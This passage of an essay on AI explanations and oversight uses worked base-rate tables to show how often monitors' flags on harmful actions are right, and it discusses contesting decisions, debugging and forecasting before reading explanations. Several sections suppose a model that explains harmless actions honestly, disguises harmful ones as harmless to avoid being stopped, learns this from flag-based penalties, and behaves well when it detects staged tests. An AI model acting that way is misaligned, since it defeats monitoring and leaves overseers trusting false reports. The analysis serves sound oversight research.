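Now suppose that the same model is in use, and that a person or a second model reads its explanation of each action. The reader flags 90% of harmful actions and only 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90, which is far stronger evidence than heavy smoking was for airway disease, but the starting odds are one to 999:

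Odds after a flag: (1 ÷ 999) × 90 = 0.09, which is a probability of 8.3%

To make half the flags right, the reader would have to cut false alarms from 1% to 0.09%.

The flags are still useful. They narrow 100,000 actions to 1,089 that need a closer look, including nine tenths of the harmful ones. A second check that catches 90% of the harmful actions in this group and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 81 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones, so 62% of its flags would be right. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same explanation, a misleading one could make both checks wrong.

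But the simulatability gain is negative, because always predicting "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time, while predicting "harmful" after every flag is right 99.0% of the time.

People also find it hard to stay alert when 11 of every 12 alarms are false, or when nearly everything they review is fine. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that as AI errors become rarer, organizations have to pay people sharply more to keep checking consistently, and may rationally accept occasional failures instead.

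### Models with a reason to mislead

Experiments with ordinary models may be the wrong source for the 90% figure in this example. In most of the prediction experiments, the model had no obvious incentive to misreport why it classified a patient as healthy. When a model fails to mention a hint it followed, the omission may not be deliberate.

If people reward a model for sounding unbiased, it may learn to give unbiased-sounding reasons for biased decisions. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking which changes to a case made it more likely that all five predictors would be wrong after reading the explanation. In income forecasts, changing a person's education made such failures about 1.4 times as likely, and changing their occupation made them about 1.25 times as likely. Changing sex, race or age made no difference. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used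 the most relevant facts, and showed little sign of concealing prejudice.

That is reassuring about those models on those questions, but it is weak evidence about a model that is trying to avoid being stopped. Such a model could explain its harmless actions accurately and misreport only the harmful ones. Since 999 actions in 1,000 are harmless, its explanations would still score well on any general test of prediction.

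The monitoring team might not notice either. Suppose the model learns to describe harmful actions so that they look like harmless ones, and the reader flags only 1% of each. The likelihood ratio of a flag then falls from 90 to 1. The team catches one harmful action instead of 90, but the total number of flags falls only from 1,089 to 1,000.

A developer can cause this by accident. If a model loses reward whenever a reader flags its explanation, it can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by describing the same behavior differently. Both would reduce the number of flags, so to tell which happened, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the explanations, such as a record of what the model did.

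Human explainers can have similar motives. In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative explainers from those whose interests conflict with the reader's. For example, a lender may not want rejected applicants to know which small change would get them approved. Standard methods often produce quite different explanations of the same decision, so the lender can choose one that is defensible but uninformative. Luxburg therefore doubts that a legal right to an explanation achieves much in such cases.

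### Uses that don't depend on prediction

People want explanations for other reasons too, and it would be a mistake to judge those uses by simulatability gain.

One use of an explanation is to contest a decision. A woman refused a loan because of a debt she has already repaid can ask the bank to correct its records. She needs an explanation that is true of her case, but she doesn't need to predict what the model will do with anyone else's application. Luxburg's objection still applies if the bank can choose among several explanations. In a related argument for the AI Act, the European Commission says that people can't easily tell whether a hiring or benefits decision was unfair if nobody can find out why the system made it.

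An explanation can also help to assign responsibility, partly because it commits the organization that gives it. If a bank tells one applicant that it rejects anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and then approves another with debt at 45%, the first applicant has grounds for complaint. The bank has to defend the rule or admit that it did not apply it, and a court can examine the rule it stated. This works even if the rule did not describe well how the model worked, because the bank is answerable for what it said.

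Engineers mainly use explanations to find bugs. A heatmap that highlights snow in a picture of a husky suggests that the model has learned the wrong thing, and engineers can check by testing it on new pictures of huskies on grass. Explanations can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for this purpose. If one explanation in five points to a real fault and each takes ten minutes to test, an engineer finds a fault about every 50 minutes. An overseer who approved decisions based on the same explanations would be wrong much more often than right.

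Researchers use explanations to form hypotheses. Someone who reads that a model rejected an applicant for "unclear communication" might wonder whether it penalizes informal writing, then rewrite 100 applications in a formal style and compare the decisions. The explanation only has to suggest an experiment worth running, because the evidence comes from the experiment. This may be the most valuable use of explanations for safety, since researchers can't measure a behavior they haven't thought to look for.

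### Predicting first and reading second

An overseer who does want better predictions can find out whether explanations provide them. The procedure takes little more than a habit of writing things down:

1. Look at the base rate and a few similar examples, and write down the probability that the system will do the thing in question.
2. Read the explanation, think of a reason why the first forecast might be right after all, and write down a second probability.
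3. When the outcome is known, score both forecasts, for example with the Brier penalty.
4. Keep using the kinds of explanation that improve the score, and stop showing the others to people who have to make forecasts.

No study covered here has tested the whole procedure, but several findings indirectly support making a forecast first. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people who had explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. Someone who has to commit to a forecast before the explanation appears has to look at the plan.

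In an experiment with 290 participants, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared giving people a recommendation with having them work from hypotheses. Accuracy was the same, but people who got recommendations required less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. The effect was as strong in experts as in novices. The experiment tested recommendations rather than explanations, so it supports only the general idea of forming a view before seeing the system's answer.

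Recording both forecasts also keeps the first one available. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined people and AI models did better than either alone because the two made different mistakes, which canceled out. A person who reads the system's reasoning first is likely to share more of its mistakes, so fewer would cancel out.

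The scores may also help overseers judge how well they understand a system. The crowd workers who used the loan-default model overrated their understanding until they saw how few of its predictions they had guessed correctly. Overseers who kept a running record of their scores would get that correction regularly.

A second forecast can improve simply because the person has thought about the case for longer, which is a problem with Hong and Roth's two-point gain. An organization can allow for this by withholding the explanation in a random half of cases and asking for a second forecast anyway. It also needs enough cases to distinguish a benefit from chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations lower the average Brier penalty by 0.01, and that the effect on individual forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.15. Chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.011 over 200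 cases, slightly more than the benefit, and by 0.005 over 900 cases.

Few loan officers will make 900 forecasts about one model before the developer updates it, so an organization would have to pool forecasts from many people. It could also screen explanations with a language model, then test the promising ones on staff. Once it has enough scored cases, it can code the explanations as inputs to a formula, as in the bank example.

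None of this works for harms that occur once in 1,000 actions, because 900 forecasts would probably cover at most one such harm. An overseer can add staged cases that give the model an opportunity and a reason to do harm, and score forecasts of what it does. But a model that detects the staging may behave well and give honest explanations in those cases, so good scores would not show how useful its explanations are when it does not detect a test.
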